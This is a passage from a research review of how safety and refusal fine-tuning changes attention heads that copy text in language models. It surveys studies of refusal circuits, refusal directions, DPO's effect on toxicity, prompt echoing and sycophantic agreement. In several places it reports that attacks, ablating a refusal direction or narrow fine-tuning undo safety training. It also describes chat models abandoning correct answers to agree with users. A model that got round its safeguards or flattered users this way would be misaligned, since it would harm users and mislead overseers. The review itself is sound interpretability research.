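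Two cases fit less well. GPT-2 Small already completed about 98 percent of the name sentences correctly, according to Wang and colleagues, yet training on them increased the correct name's lead more than sevenfold. The training loss keeps falling as the model becomes more confident in a right answer, so training may strengthen a useful circuit rather than leave it unchanged. A circuit can also lose importance without any training against it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) followed the circuit for such sentences through the pretraining of OLMo-2-1B. Its measure of how much the task depends on the circuit was 50 to 70 percent for most of pretraining, but 9 to 13 percent after the last stage, which used a relatively small amount of curated text. Other heads may have taken over, but a study that tested only the original circuit would miss them.

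The explanation is also easy to apply after the fact, because nobody has an independent measure of which change is easiest for training to make. It does imply, however, that refusal training should leave the copying heads largely unchanged. Chat models still have to quote documents and edit code, so most of post-training still relies on copying, and a base model can already complete a refusal once it has the opening words. Training a model to replace offensive words while it copies the rest of a text would be more likely to change these heads, because copying an offensive word would then be an error.

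## Which parts of the network safety fine-tuning changes

If refusal training doesn't change the copying heads, it must change another part of the network. Several studies found changes in the MLP layers, which don't move text between positions. But most of these studies examined only those layers, so they don't rule out changes in the attention heads.

### A change that responds to unsafe requests

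In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied safety training in an artificial setting like the one in the research on wrappers, which Jain also led. They start from the premise that whether a request is unsafe depends on the combination of its task and its subject. For example, "design a bomb" is unsafe, but "design a bicycle" and "tell me the history of bombs" are harmless.

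In their setup, an input consists of task tokens and text from an artificial grammar. Each task token stands for a rule that replaces every symbol in the text with another one, and the model has to write out the result. Once the model can do this, the researchers label some combinations of task and text unsafe and train it to answer those with a special null token, the equivalent of "I can't help with that". They compare supervised fine-tuning on the safe response, DPO, and unlearning, which combines supervised fine-tuning with a penalty for the unsafe response.

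After training, the activations for safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters, most clearly in the deeper layers. DPO and unlearning separated them further than supervised training did. To find the cause, the researchers took the first weight matrix of an MLP layer and subtracted its values from before safety training:

ΔW = W(after) − W(before)

Subtracting the original weight matrix from the safety fine-tuned one gives a difference whose outputs lie mostly in directions the original matrix hardly uses. These outputs are large for unsafe inputs and very small for safe ones.

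The technical name for the unused directions is a null space, and two dimensions are enough to show the idea. Suppose the old matrix and the change are

W(before) = [1 1; 0 0], which turns the input (x, y) into (x + y, 0)

ΔW = [0 0; 0 1], which turns the input (x, y) into (0, y)

The old matrix can write only along the first axis. The second axis is the null space of its transpose, which contains the output directions that the old matrix never produces. (The null space of the matrix itself, which isn't relevant here, contains the inputs that it turns into zero, such as (1, −1).) In this example, y stands for how harmful a request is. Before safety training, the safe input (3, 0) and the unsafe input (1, 2) both produce (3, 0), so later layers can't distinguish them. Afterwards, the outputs for safe requests are unchanged, but the unsafe input produces (3, 2). Later layers can use the second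 number to trigger a refusal.

The alignment with unused directions is not very surprising. The first matrix of an MLP layer writes to a space several times larger than the one it reads from, so even a random change would fall mostly in directions the old weights don't use. The comparison with ordinary instruction fine-tuning is more informative, because the changes from that training overlapped more with the old weights.

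An intervention also supports the explanation. The researchers scaled the weight change ΔW by different values of α and added it to the old weights, giving W(before) + αΔW. Raising α mainly affected the model's behaviour on unsafe inputs. With α above 1, the model from supervised training resisted attacks better and did as well as before on safe inputs.

The attacks show that safety training had not removed the model's ability to carry out unsafe tasks. Successful attacks produced activations close to those of safe inputs, so ΔW had little effect and the model carried out the unsafe task as it had before safety training. One kind of attack succeeded 97.2 percent of the time against a DPO-trained model. By analogy, a chat model that failed to recognise the letter as insulting would copy it.

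But the analysis covers only MLP layers, and the weight comparison mainly covers the last two blocks of the network. The researchers found similar patterns in Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, but they compared base models with chat models, which measures the effects of all post-training, not just safety fine-tuning.

### How DPO reduces toxic language

A model can also become safer without refusing, by using less offensive language. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, had a simple explanation of how DPO achieves this. The output of an MLP layer is a sum over its neurons,

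MLP output = Σ over i of m(i) · v(i)

where v(i) is the fixed vector that neuron i writes and m(i) is how strongly the input activates it. Some of these vectors promote swear words and slurs. On the early account, DPO leaves the toxic vectors in place and makes the model less toxic by activating them less.

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, (2024) found that changes in the activations of the most toxic neurons explain only a small part of DPO's effect. They trained four models with DPO, from GPT-2 Medium to Llama-3.1-8B, and had them continue 1,199 prompts that tend to produce toxic text. In each original model, they set the 256 neurons most aligned with toxicity to their average activations after DPO. This reproduced 24 percent of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2 Medium and 17 percent in Mistral-7B, but only about 3 percent in Llama-3.1-8B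 and Gemma-2-2B.

To find the rest, they measured how much each neuron's output moved away from a direction w that represents toxicity:

reduction(i) = [ m(i) · v(i) before − m(i) · v(i) after ] · w / ‖w‖

The effect was spread over all the MLP neurons. Between 52 and 58 percent of them moved away from toxicity and the rest moved towards it, but the model became less toxic because the first group had the larger combined effect. The vectors v(i) hardly changed, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 between those before training and those after.

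Patching all the neurons that had moved away from toxicity reduced it more than DPO did in GPT-2 Medium and Mistral-7B, and slightly less in the other two models. Patching can exceed DPO's effect because it leaves out every neuron that moved toward toxicity. The experiment doesn't show which of DPO's weight changes caused these shifts. A neuron's activation depends on its input, so changes in earlier attention heads could have contributed.

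Training against toxic language poses a different risk to copying than refusal training does, because it makes insults less likely in any text the model writes. When such a model copies the insulting letter and reaches "parasite", the copying heads raise that word's score, while thousands of MLP neurons may each lower it slightly. The copy could therefore contain a milder word even if the heads work exactly as before. Yang and colleagues tested open-ended continuations, so it isn't clear how often this would happen when the model has the original text in its context.

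### Refusal circuits in base models

Refusal training may also build on something already in the base model. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, looked for small sets of MLP neurons that can produce refusals by themselves. They kept the model's weights fixed and learned a mask that switches each neuron on or off. The search rewarded small selections of neurons that produced refusals on their own, while the remaining neurons on their own produced harmful answers.

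They report such circuits, each with less than 1 percent of the MLP neurons, in three models they call base models. But according to their appendix, the Mistral model was instruction-tuned, so only Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B are true base models. The intact models refused 48, 35 and 16 percent of one set of harmful requests, with Mistral refusing the fewest. When reduced to the circuit alone, each model refused all of these requests, and with the circuit removed, it refused none. On a second set of requests, the researchers also compared removing the circuit with removing the same number of random neurons.

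| Model | Harmful answers, intact model | Without the circuit | Without as many random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 48.4% | 91.2% | 49.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 32.7% | 88.7% | 64.2% |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 42.1% | 88.1% | 35.2% |

The result for Llama is convincing. In Qwen, removing random neurons nearly doubled the share of harmful answers, so part of the effect probably comes from general damage. The perfect refusal rate of the isolated circuits is also weaker evidence than it seems. The search used only harmful requests, so a circuit that outputs "I can't" for every request would score just as well. Choosing which neurons to keep is also a form of training, and it may have created some of the ability it was meant to find.

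Yu and colleagues then trained Llama-3-8B to refuse and searched for the circuit again at each checkpoint, starting from the one found at the previous checkpoint. They measured overlap as the number of neurons two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. The overlap between neighbouring checkpoints fell from 98 percent at the start to 78 percent after 20 checkpoints. Independent searches of a single checkpoint found circuits that could each produce refusals but overlapped by only 26 percent. That is far more than the roughly 0.4 percent expected by chance, but it means a model has many possible refusal circuits. Some of the drift between checkpoints may therefore reflect which circuit the search happened to find, rather than a gradual change during training.

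The search covered only MLP neurons and could not have found an attention head, however important, so it can't show that refusal training left the copying heads unchanged.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained only the neurons in the refusal circuit and froze everything else, including all the attention weights. Supervised training of these neurons lowered Llama-3-8B's share of harmful answers on the second set of requests from 50.3 to 5.7 percent. Training the same number of random MLP neurons lowered it to 18.9 percent, and ordinary training, which could also change the attention weights, lowered it to 17.0 percent. A model can evidently learn to refuse without any change to the weights of its copying heads. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues had found that a chat model stays nearly as safe with the attention weights of its base model.

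The restricted training worked less well than ordinary training on harmful requests worded to resemble harmless ones. The model gave a harmful answer to these 62.0 percent of the time, compared with 64.5 percent before training and 50.5 percent after ordinary training. Recognising less obvious harm may require changes elsewhere in the network, possibly in attention. Developers don't normally freeze the attention weights, so ordinary refusal training may change parts of the network that the experiment shows it can leave unchanged.

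### The weights of the attention heads

When training can change every weight, it still seems to change the MLP layers most. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) introduces PreSafe, a method that trains reasoning models to judge whether a request is safe before they start reasoning. The largest relative changes were in the two matrices that carry information into the MLP neurons, especially in deeper layers. The MLP output matrix and the four attention matrices changed comparatively little. However, this evidence comes from one unusual training method, and a small change in the right part of a matrix can have a large effect.

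Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, measured that effect directly. They used a second model to judge how safe the answers to harmful requests were, and calculated how sensitive this safety score S was to each weight θ:

importance(θ) = | σ(θ) · ∂S/∂θ |

Here σ is the standard deviation of the weights, a proxy for how far a weight is likely to move during training. In dense models, where every token passes through the same weights, many of the most important weights were in the MLPs and attention value matrices of the middle layers. The value matrix, W_V, is one of the two matrices that make up a head's OV circuit. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their MLP blocks, the important weights were mostly in late MLP layers.

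The measure does find weights that affect how often a model gives harmful answers. In the Llama-3-8B chat model, adding random noise to the 1 percent of weights it ranked highest raised the share of harmful answers from 15.3 to 59.1 percent. Adding the same noise to a random 1 percent raised it only to 15.6 percent. Training the top-ranked weights can also reduce harmful answers. After 100 training steps on the top 1 percent of weights in the Llama-3-8B base model, its share of harmful answers to a set of adversarial prompts fell from 62.5 to 19.1 percent.

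This is the best reason to doubt that safety training affects only MLP layers. Yin and Steinhardt found induction heads mostly in early-middle layers, so training that changes value matrices in the middle of the network could affect some of them. In Llama-3-8B, four heads share each value matrix, so a change meant for a safety head would also change the output of three other heads. Qi, Wu and colleagues didn't identify individual heads or test copying. The sensitive weights may also not be the ones that a developer's own safety training changed.

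### Small changes in activations

Another approach is to compare the residual stream before and after safety training. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) trained separate copies of one model on refusal, logical inference, mathematics and tool use. The refusal copy was trained on 2,000 examples. Chopra compared activations in three of the model's 26 layers, and also translated them into features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of these directions have a recognisable meaning, such as apologies or computer code.

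| Similarity before and after refusal training (1 = same direction) | Layer 7 | Layer 13 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.980 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 0.898 | 0.883 | 0.707 |

The raw activations look almost unchanged, but a cosine similarity close to 1 can be misleading. If two vectors of equal length have a similarity of 0.980, their difference is still about 20 percent as long as either one. A sparse autoencoder also sets features below a threshold to zero, so a small shift can switch some of them on or off. The two rows are therefore compatible. Refusal training made a fairly small change to the residual stream that affected many features.

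Chopra also concludes that safety training, unlike the other three tasks, disrupts mostly features in earlier layers, citing 30 flipped features in layer 7 and 10 in layer 22. But these counts don't measure how many features flipped in each layer. Chopra picked out the directions of change that flipped unusually many features, then listed the ten most frequently flipped features for each direction. Safety training had three such directions in layer 7 and one in layer 22, which gives 30 and 10. The counts for the other tasks are also ten times the number of directions. The similarities in the table suggest the opposite of Chopra's conclusion, with by far the largest change in layer 22.

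The starting model, Gemma 3 1B IT, had already gone through instruction tuning. The experiment therefore shows what additional refusal training does to a small chat model, and the first round of safety training might have had different effects. The results imply that the input to the copying heads changes somewhat even if the heads' weights don't. This affects the heads' output only if the change falls in directions that their QK or OV circuits read.

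### Refusal directions before and after post-training

Even if base models contain weak refusal circuits, chat models may refuse in a different way. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) calculated a refusal direction in three versions of Llama-3.1-8B: the base model, Meta's chat model (Instruct), and Tülu 3 SFT, which another developer made from the same base model using only supervised fine-tuning. The base model's direction had very low cosine similarity to the other two. They then removed each direction on harmful requests and added it on harmless ones.

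| Model | Direction taken from | Harmful requests refused after removing it | Harmless requests refused after adding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 SFT | no change made | 99% | 1% |
| Tülu 3 SFT | itself | 79% | 100% |
| Tülu 3 SFT | base model | 99% | 85% |
| Instruct | no change made | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct | itself | 1% | 100% |
| Instruct | Tülu 3 SFT | 36% | 98% |
| Instruct | base model | 95% | 8% |

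The base model's direction had almost no effect on Instruct, while the direction from Tülu 3 SFT worked well there, even though Instruct and Tülu 3 SFT had different post-training. Post-training therefore seems to produce a refusal direction that the base model didn't rely on. However, adding the base model's direction did make Tülu 3 SFT refuse 85 percent of harmless requests. Even in the base model, removing this direction only reduced refusals from 21 to 17 percent. It may mostly represent that a topic is harmful.

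Other parts of the model changed much less. A direction that separates true from false statements was very similar in all three versions, and the base model's direction controlled the trained models' judgments about as well as their own did. The models also stored facts in nearly the same places, with correlations of about 0.98 or higher. So post-training can change how a model refuses without changing everything else, but Du and colleagues didn't study copying.

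The direction also depends on how the model learned to refuse. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways: supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning with written reasoning before each response, and ORPO, a preference method related to DPO. The two supervised methods used the same 20,000 prompts, a fifth of them about safety. ORPO needs pairs of responses and used a different set of 11,179 prompts, so its results may partly reflect the data. In all three models, each method produced a different refusal direction, and the direction from training with written reasoning differed most from the other two.

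The components behind refusal also varied. After plain supervised training of Llama, one attention head in layer 30 had the largest effect, and it worked against refusal. With reasoning added, an MLP layer that promoted refusal became more important. In Qwen, MLP layers mattered most under all three methods. In Gemma, the ranking of components under supervised training and ORPO isn't reliable, because it changed considerably when the researchers resampled the prompts.

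A finding that refusal training spares the copying heads in one model may therefore not hold for another model or training method. The study doesn't test whether the head that opposes refusal in Llama also copies text. The researchers released their models, so others should be able to run the test with repeated random tokens on them and on their base models. That still wouldn't separate the effect of refusal training from that of the harmless examples, because there is no version trained on the harmless examples alone.

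### What "shallow" means

Researchers often call safety training shallow, but they mean several different things by it. One is that safety depends on few weights, which the noise experiment and the circuits of MLP neurons support. But the toxicity result shows that training can spread its effect over nearly every neuron, even if changing a few weights would have been enough. A small share of the weights can also contain all the important copying heads. In Llama-2-7b, the 32 token induction heads whose removal stopped exact copying contain about 67 million weights, or 1 percent of the model.

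"Shallow" can also mean that safety training changes mainly the late layers. If it changed only those layers, the heads in earlier layers, including most induction heads, would process a given text exactly as before. The evidence is mixed. Jain, Lubana and colleagues found the clearest separation in deep layers, and PreSafe changed those layers most. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) instead scaled the weights of one layer at a time, from the 11th to the last, and found that refusals in the Llama 3 chat model depended most on the 13th of its 32 layers. The important value matrices were also in the middle layers. Some copying heads are in late layers, including the ones that copy names in GPT-2 Small, so changes to late layers could still affect them.

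The best-supported claim is that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply, but this claim describes the model's predictions, not the attention heads that produce them.

Some researchers have found that safety training is easy to undo. Qi, Wu and colleagues trained a random 10 percent of the weights in the Llama-3-8B chat model on school mathematics, and the model's share of harmful answers rose from 15.0 to 26.1 percent. When they trained only the 10 percent of weights that mattered least for safety, the share was 15.6 percent. Removing the refusal direction undoes far more of the training in many chat models. Easy reversal is good evidence that a model has kept the ability to do what it refuses to do, but its copying heads could still have changed before the reversal. The name-copying heads in GPT-2 Small changed in this way, and retraining restored them.

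## Copying heads before and after post-training

The most direct way to test whether post-training changes copying heads is to score the same heads in a base model and in the chat model trained from it. Researchers have done this for retrieval heads, which copy from long documents, and for several kinds of heads with functions close to copying. Most of these comparisons cover post-training as a whole, and no one appears to have published induction scores from before and after refusal training alone.

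### Retrieval heads

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, hid a sentence, called the needle, in up to 50,000 tokens of unrelated text. One needle recommended a sandwich in Dolores Park, in sunny weather, as the best way to spend time in San Francisco. They then asked the model a question that only the needle answers, and checked what each head attended to while the model wrote its reply. A head gets credit for a token if the model is generating a token from the needle and the head attends most strongly to that same token inside the needle. If k is the set of tokens in the needle and g(h) is the set of tokens credited to head h, then

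retrieval score(h) = |g(h) ∩ k| / |k|

A head's retrieval score is the fraction of the needle's tokens that it is credited with copying, so a head credited with nine of ten tokens scores 0.9. Induction heads can also score high, because they attend to the next token once copying has begun. But unlike the prefix-matching score, the retrieval score doesn't require the current token to match an earlier one, so it also includes heads that find the first word of the answer.

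Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model and counted every head above 0.1 as a retrieval head. Between 3 and 6 percent of heads qualified, and 45 to 73 percent scored exactly zero.

They then compared base models with models derived from them. Two of these were chat models, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Qwen1.5-14B-Chat. Others had been pretrained further on long texts or converted into mixture-of-experts models. The correlation between head scores was above 0.8 for a base model and its variant, and below 0.1 for models from different families. A low correlation is expected between unrelated models because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. The high correlation within a family therefore means that chat training mostly left the retrieval heads in the same places.

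Retrieval heads also still matter in a chat model. Removing them from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 lowered its score on questions about recent news articles by up to 23.1 percent, while removing random heads made no significant difference. In the needle test, models without their strongest retrieval heads typically gave only part of the hidden sentence. When Wu and colleagues removed more heads, the models made up answers. If safety training had damaged these heads, we would expect a chat model to make the same mistakes when quoting a harmless contract.

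### What a high correlation leaves open

A correlation ignores scale, so if chat training had halved every head's score, the correlation would still be exactly 1. It can also stay high when an important head stops copying. Suppose 95 of a model's 100 heads score 0 and the other five score 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If training reduces the second-strongest head to 0 and leaves the rest alone, the correlation is still 0.84.

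The retrieval score also depends on where a head attends, not on how strongly it writes. Training could weaken the OV circuit of every retrieval head without changing their scores, as long as the model still generated the right tokens. In the insulting letter example, this could reduce the copying head's contribution to "Dear" from 6 to 4 without affecting its score.

The needle tests also don't measure how a model uses these heads on text it might refuse to copy. Researchers can't easily extend the retrieval score to such text, because a model that refuses generates almost none of the text's tokens, so every head would score close to zero whether or not training had changed it. A researcher could instead put the text into the model's reply and record what each head attends to at every token.

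Finally, the score misses some of the heads that copying from a long text depends on. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, scored heads by how much the tokens of a question attend to the passage that answers it:

query score(h) = average over question tokens of [ total attention from that token to the passage ]

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, only 8 of the top 32 query-focused heads were also among the top 32 by retrieval score, though chance would predict just one. The other 24 are important, because removing the 32 query-focused heads made the model fail the needle test almost completely, while removing the 32 retrieval heads did much less damage. Presumably many of these 24 find the right passage, and other heads then copy from it word for word. Zhang and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models, so it isn't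 known whether post-training changed these heads.

### Prompt echoing

In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, Okulska, Naskręcki and colleagues (2026) studied prompt echoing, a fault in which a chat model repeats the user's prompt instead of answering it. They tested six small instruction-tuned models on 768 prompts likely to cause it. Half were texts that a model had already echoed at least once in ten tries. They made the other half by giving a model its own last answer as a new prompt, ten times in a row. These prompts often read like an assistant's writing, with no request in them.

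Echoes were rare even on these prompts. With ordinary random sampling, Gemma 3n had the highest rate, echoing in 9 percent of its replies on the second set. Random sampling alone doesn't explain the echoes, because most of the models echoed more often when they always chose the most probable token. Under that setting, SmolLM2 echoed on 12.5 percent of the second set.

To find out what keeps an echo going, the researchers took 128 other prompts that hadn't produced echoes. They started the model's reply with the first two, three or five tokens of the prompt and let the model continue. They counted a reply as an echo if it began with at least 40 percent of the prompt.

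A separate experiment on the original 768 prompts ablated the eight heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in each model. A control ablated 16 random heads. Each model gave 15,360 replies under each condition.

| Model | Echo rate after 2 forced tokens | Echo rate after 5 forced tokens | Echoes, all heads intact | Echoes without the top 8 copying heads | Echoes without 16 random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
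| Gemma 3n E4B | 16.1% | 39.9% | 764 | 1 | 715 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 11.7% | 26.1% | 302 | 11 | 226 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 1.7% | 7.7% | 109 | 1 | 86 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.4% | 20.2% | 96 | 7 | 43 |
| OLMo-2 13B | 1.8% | 7.9% | 53 | 6 | 54 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 12.7% | 39.8% | 10 | 1 | 5 |

The results of forcing a reply's first tokens fit what we know about the induction circuit, which can continue a copy but can't begin one. But even after five forced tokens, most replies stopped copying the prompt before reaching 40 percent of it. Other parts of these models evidently make an ordinary answer more likely.

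The ablations show that the copying heads are needed for the echoes, most clearly in Gemma 3n. Removing eight copying heads eliminated all but one of its 764 echoes, while removing 16 random heads left 715. All of these echoes were partial, meaning that the reply stopped copying the prompt before reaching its end. The evidence from Llama 3.2 is weaker because removing random heads also cut its partial echoes, from 94 to 42. Qwen3.5 had too few echoes for its results to mean much. Ablation could also stop the echoes by reducing a model's output to nonsense, and the echo counts alone can't rule this out.

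These results show that a chat model still has working induction heads after post-training. The heads that score highly on random tokens also drive copying in a conversation. The results don't show that the heads are unchanged, because Okulska and colleagues didn't test the base models. Training could have reduced a head's output by a third, and removing that head might still stop the copying.

Instruction tuning trains a model to answer prompts and does little to encourage repeating them, yet the heads that can repeat them still work. The training probably made other continuations more likely, as the hypothesis predicts for refusal. However, a base model would rarely have seen examples that treated repeating the prompt as a mistake to correct, so there may have been little pressure on these heads to change.

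### Carrying an answer and carrying an opinion

The most detailed comparison of heads before and after post-training comes from research on sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to agree with users who are wrong. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, gave models multiple-choice science questions in three versions. In the plain version of one question, the model correctly answers (D), helium. In the second, the user adds "I believe the answer is (B)", and the model switches to (B), hydrogen. In the third, the user states no opinion, but the researchers swap the two letters, so the correct answer, helium, is now (B).

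The model's answer changes from (D) to (B) in both altered versions, but only one of them contains an opinion. The researchers patched the output of one head at a time from the plain version into each altered version. If Δ is the logit of the original letter minus the logit of the new one, the effect of a head is

effect = ( Δ with the patch − Δ in the altered version ) / ( Δ in the plain version − Δ in the altered version )

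An effect of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the original preference.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a group of heads from layer 17 onwards had large effects in both altered versions. Chen and colleagues call them answer retrieval heads because they move the letter of the chosen answer to the end of the prompt, whether that answer is right or wrong. A second group, several layers earlier, mattered only when the user had stated an opinion. Patching four of these earlier heads reduced the share of answers that followed the user's opinion from 100 to 13.5 percent.

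The opinion heads aren't induction heads. Seven of the model's 1,024 heads scored in the top 5 percent on both prefix matching and copying, and none of the ten strongest opinion heads was among them. The opinion heads also responded when the user described hydrogen as "the lightest and most abundant element" without naming it or giving its letter. They seem to carry a pointer to the user's preferred answer, which later heads use to retrieve the answer.

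The researchers then repeated the experiment on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B.

| Base model against chat model | Answer retrieval heads (late layers) | Opinion heads (early layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Heads in the top ten of both models | 9 | 7 |
| Correlation between effects in the two models | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Slope (1 = same size of effect) | 1.01 | 1.33 |
| Average effect of the ten strongest heads, base model | 0.117 | 0.051 |
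| Average effect of the ten strongest heads, chat model | 0.118 | 0.116 |

Post-training barely changed the answer retrieval heads but more than doubled the average effect of the strongest opinion heads. This comparison includes a slope and average effects, so it would have revealed a general weakening, which the correlation of retrieval scores could not. It also measures the effect of a head's output, not just its attention.

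The doubling is probably an overestimate. The ten early heads were chosen for having the largest effects in the chat model, and heads chosen this way will tend to have smaller effects in another model, partly by chance. Across all the early heads, the slope suggests an increase of about a third. The two models also received somewhat different prompts, because the chat model kept its chat template and the base model, which has none, was given plain text. A head's effect can also grow because its input has changed or because later layers respond to it more strongly. Restoring the base model's weights in these heads, as Gupta and colleagues did in their work on misleading remarks, would help separate these explanations.

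The nearly unchanged late heads are the most relevant to copying. They do something close to it, since the letter they output is already in the prompt. But the model has to choose that letter by its meaning and produces only one token, so the result may not extend to heads that reproduce a whole page. The questions were also harmless, so the model had no reason to refuse.

The opinion heads show that post-training can considerably change the effects of some attention heads while leaving others alone. Here it changes how strongly the model responds to what the user wants, but not the step that retrieves the answer. Training could similarly lead the model to refuse the insulting letter by strengthening the components that detect an objectionable request without changing those that would copy the text.

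### Holding back an earlier answer

Chen and colleagues also studied what happens when a user objects without suggesting another answer. The model first answers correctly, the user replies "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and the model changes its answer. This comes close to suppressing a copy, because the model has to avoid repeating the correct answer already in the conversation.

When the user expressed doubt without naming an answer, only 4 of the 10 most important early heads were the same as when the user named one, and the correlation between the two sets of effects was 0.27. Some of the new heads had worked against agreement with a named answer but promoted a change of answer when the user only expressed doubt. Several of them strongly encoded the original, correct answer after the objection, and Chen and colleagues conclude that these heads suppress that answer.

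Patching shows that the heads help change the answer, but the evidence that they do so by suppression is less direct, because a probe can find the correct answer in a head's output whether that output raises or lowers the answer's logit. The objection changed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answer to 38.6 percent of the questions, but it changed Gemma-2-9B-it's answer to only 0.8 percent, too few to analyse. The comparison with the base model didn't include these heads, so they may have existed before post-training.

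If the interpretation is right, a remark by the user can make a chat model suppress something already in its context. The copy-suppression head in GPT-2 Small responds mainly to the word the model is about to repeat. A head that also responds to the user's attitude would be a better candidate for suppressing the letter only when the request is objectionable. But as with copy suppression, another part of the model would have to produce the apology.

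### Recognising the task

Before a model can copy a text, it has to recognise that copying is the task. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe "lexical task heads", whose output translates into words for the task when read with the logit lens. One such head gives "cities" for the prompt "The capital city of Japan is", and another gives "opposite" for a request for an antonym. Most of these heads aren't function-vector heads, which also represent a task but whose output doesn't usually translate into words for it.

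These heads affect the model's output. In a test with programming problems, the researchers strengthened the heads that represent Python while the model was completing JavaScript code. The model switched to Python 90 percent of the time with moderate strengthening, but only repeated the word "Python" when the heads were strengthened too much.

Three base models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, already had lexical task heads. These heads were in largely the same locations as those in the instruction-tuned versions and had comparable effects on accuracy. The tuned models had more of them for most tasks, so instruction tuning seems to add to an existing set. Some of the additional heads may contribute little, because a head needs only one matching word among its top ten on a tenth of the prompts to be counted. None of the 17 main tasks was verbatim copying.

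Post-training has a larger effect on heads that represent a task described in an instruction. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) adapted the search for function-vector heads to prompts like "Map a country to its capital city". The original search shuffles the answers in a list of examples, but this study replaced the instruction with text unrelated to the task, such as a fragment from Wikipedia, and looked for heads that restored the right answer.

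In both the base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, only 4 of the top 20 heads for instructions were also among the top 20 for examples. In both versions of Llama-3.2-3B, 7 were. The heads that responded only to instructions were on average several layers deeper than those that responded to examples in the base models, but the two groups were at almost the same depth in the chat models. Post-training didn't appear to change the heads that respond to examples. It seems to have given the models another way to recognise a task, using different heads in earlier layers.

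The depth shifts because different heads rank highest after post-training, not because any head has moved. Part of the shift could also be noise, because base models follow instructions less well, which makes their instruction heads harder to identify.

Davidson and colleagues ran a more informative experiment, transferring the task signal from the chat model to the base model. They added up the average outputs of the chat model's instruction heads for a task and inserted the sum into the base model, with no instruction in the prompt. In three of the base models they tested, accuracy rose nearly to the level that the same signal produced in the chat model. Those base models could evidently already do the tasks but lacked a strong enough signal to start them. The method had little effect in the Llama-3.2 models.

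In several of the roughly 50 tasks, the model has to give the first, middle or last word of a list, which is a simple form of copying. But the main results are averages over all tasks, so they don't show how well the transfer worked for these copying tasks.

Davidson and colleagues also compared four checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, which let them separate some stages of post-training. The task signals from instructions became more effective after supervised fine-tuning and again after DPO, but hardly changed with the final reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO both include refusal examples, along with much else. If refusal training works on the same kind of signal, it could make the model treat "copy this letter" as a request to decline before any copying head becomes active. Researchers could test this by taking the task signal from a request to copy a harmless letter and inserting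 it while the model processes the request to copy the insulting letter.

### The same function in different heads

All of these comparisons assume that a head found in one version of a model is the right one to examine in the other, but that assumption often fails during pretraining. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) tracked induction heads through the pretraining of three models with about a billion active parameters each (Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B). At each checkpoint, Xu counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the right token at least 50 times as strongly as to a typical other token.

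Induction appeared early in all three models, but the set of heads responsible for it later changed. Xu compared the first set of induction heads with the final set, dividing the number of heads in both by the number in either. The overlap was 0.33 for Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 for OLMoE. For comparison, two sets of four heads with two in common have an overlap of 0.33. In OLMoE, the two strongest early heads attended to the right token 165 and 156 times as strongly as to others, but these figures had fallen to 3 and 1 by the end of training. Another head rose from 25 to 165. OLMo lost none of its early induction heads, so its low overlap is due to the heads it gained.

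The sets contain only three to six heads at the end, so one or two heads can change the overlap a lot. The overlap stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 when Xu used stricter or looser thresholds. A head's attention pattern also doesn't fully determine whether it contributes to copying. Some former induction heads had become duplicate-token heads, which attend to earlier copies of the current token, but Xu's ablations showed that induction still depended on them. Others had become attention sinks, which attend mostly to the first token of the text, and no longer contributed.

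A model can keep the ability to copy even if different heads do the copying. To find out whether refusal training causes this change, a researcher would have to score every head for copying in the model before and after training, and ablate the strongest copying heads in each version.

Turnover on this scale is less likely in post-training. The copying heads in Xu's models changed over hundreds of billions or even trillions of tokens, and post-training is usually far shorter. The retrieval scores of base and chat models also have correlations above 0.8, which suggests that most copying heads keep their function but doesn't rule out that refusal training replaces a few of them.

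## How post-training changes a model's reliance on its context

Even if the same heads copy text before and after post-training, a chat model may rely on them less. It might fail to use a sentence in a long document, or answer from what it learned in training, even though its retrieval heads could still find the sentence. Researchers have measured this reliance directly and found that it depends heavily on the training data.

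### Recall with and without the chat template

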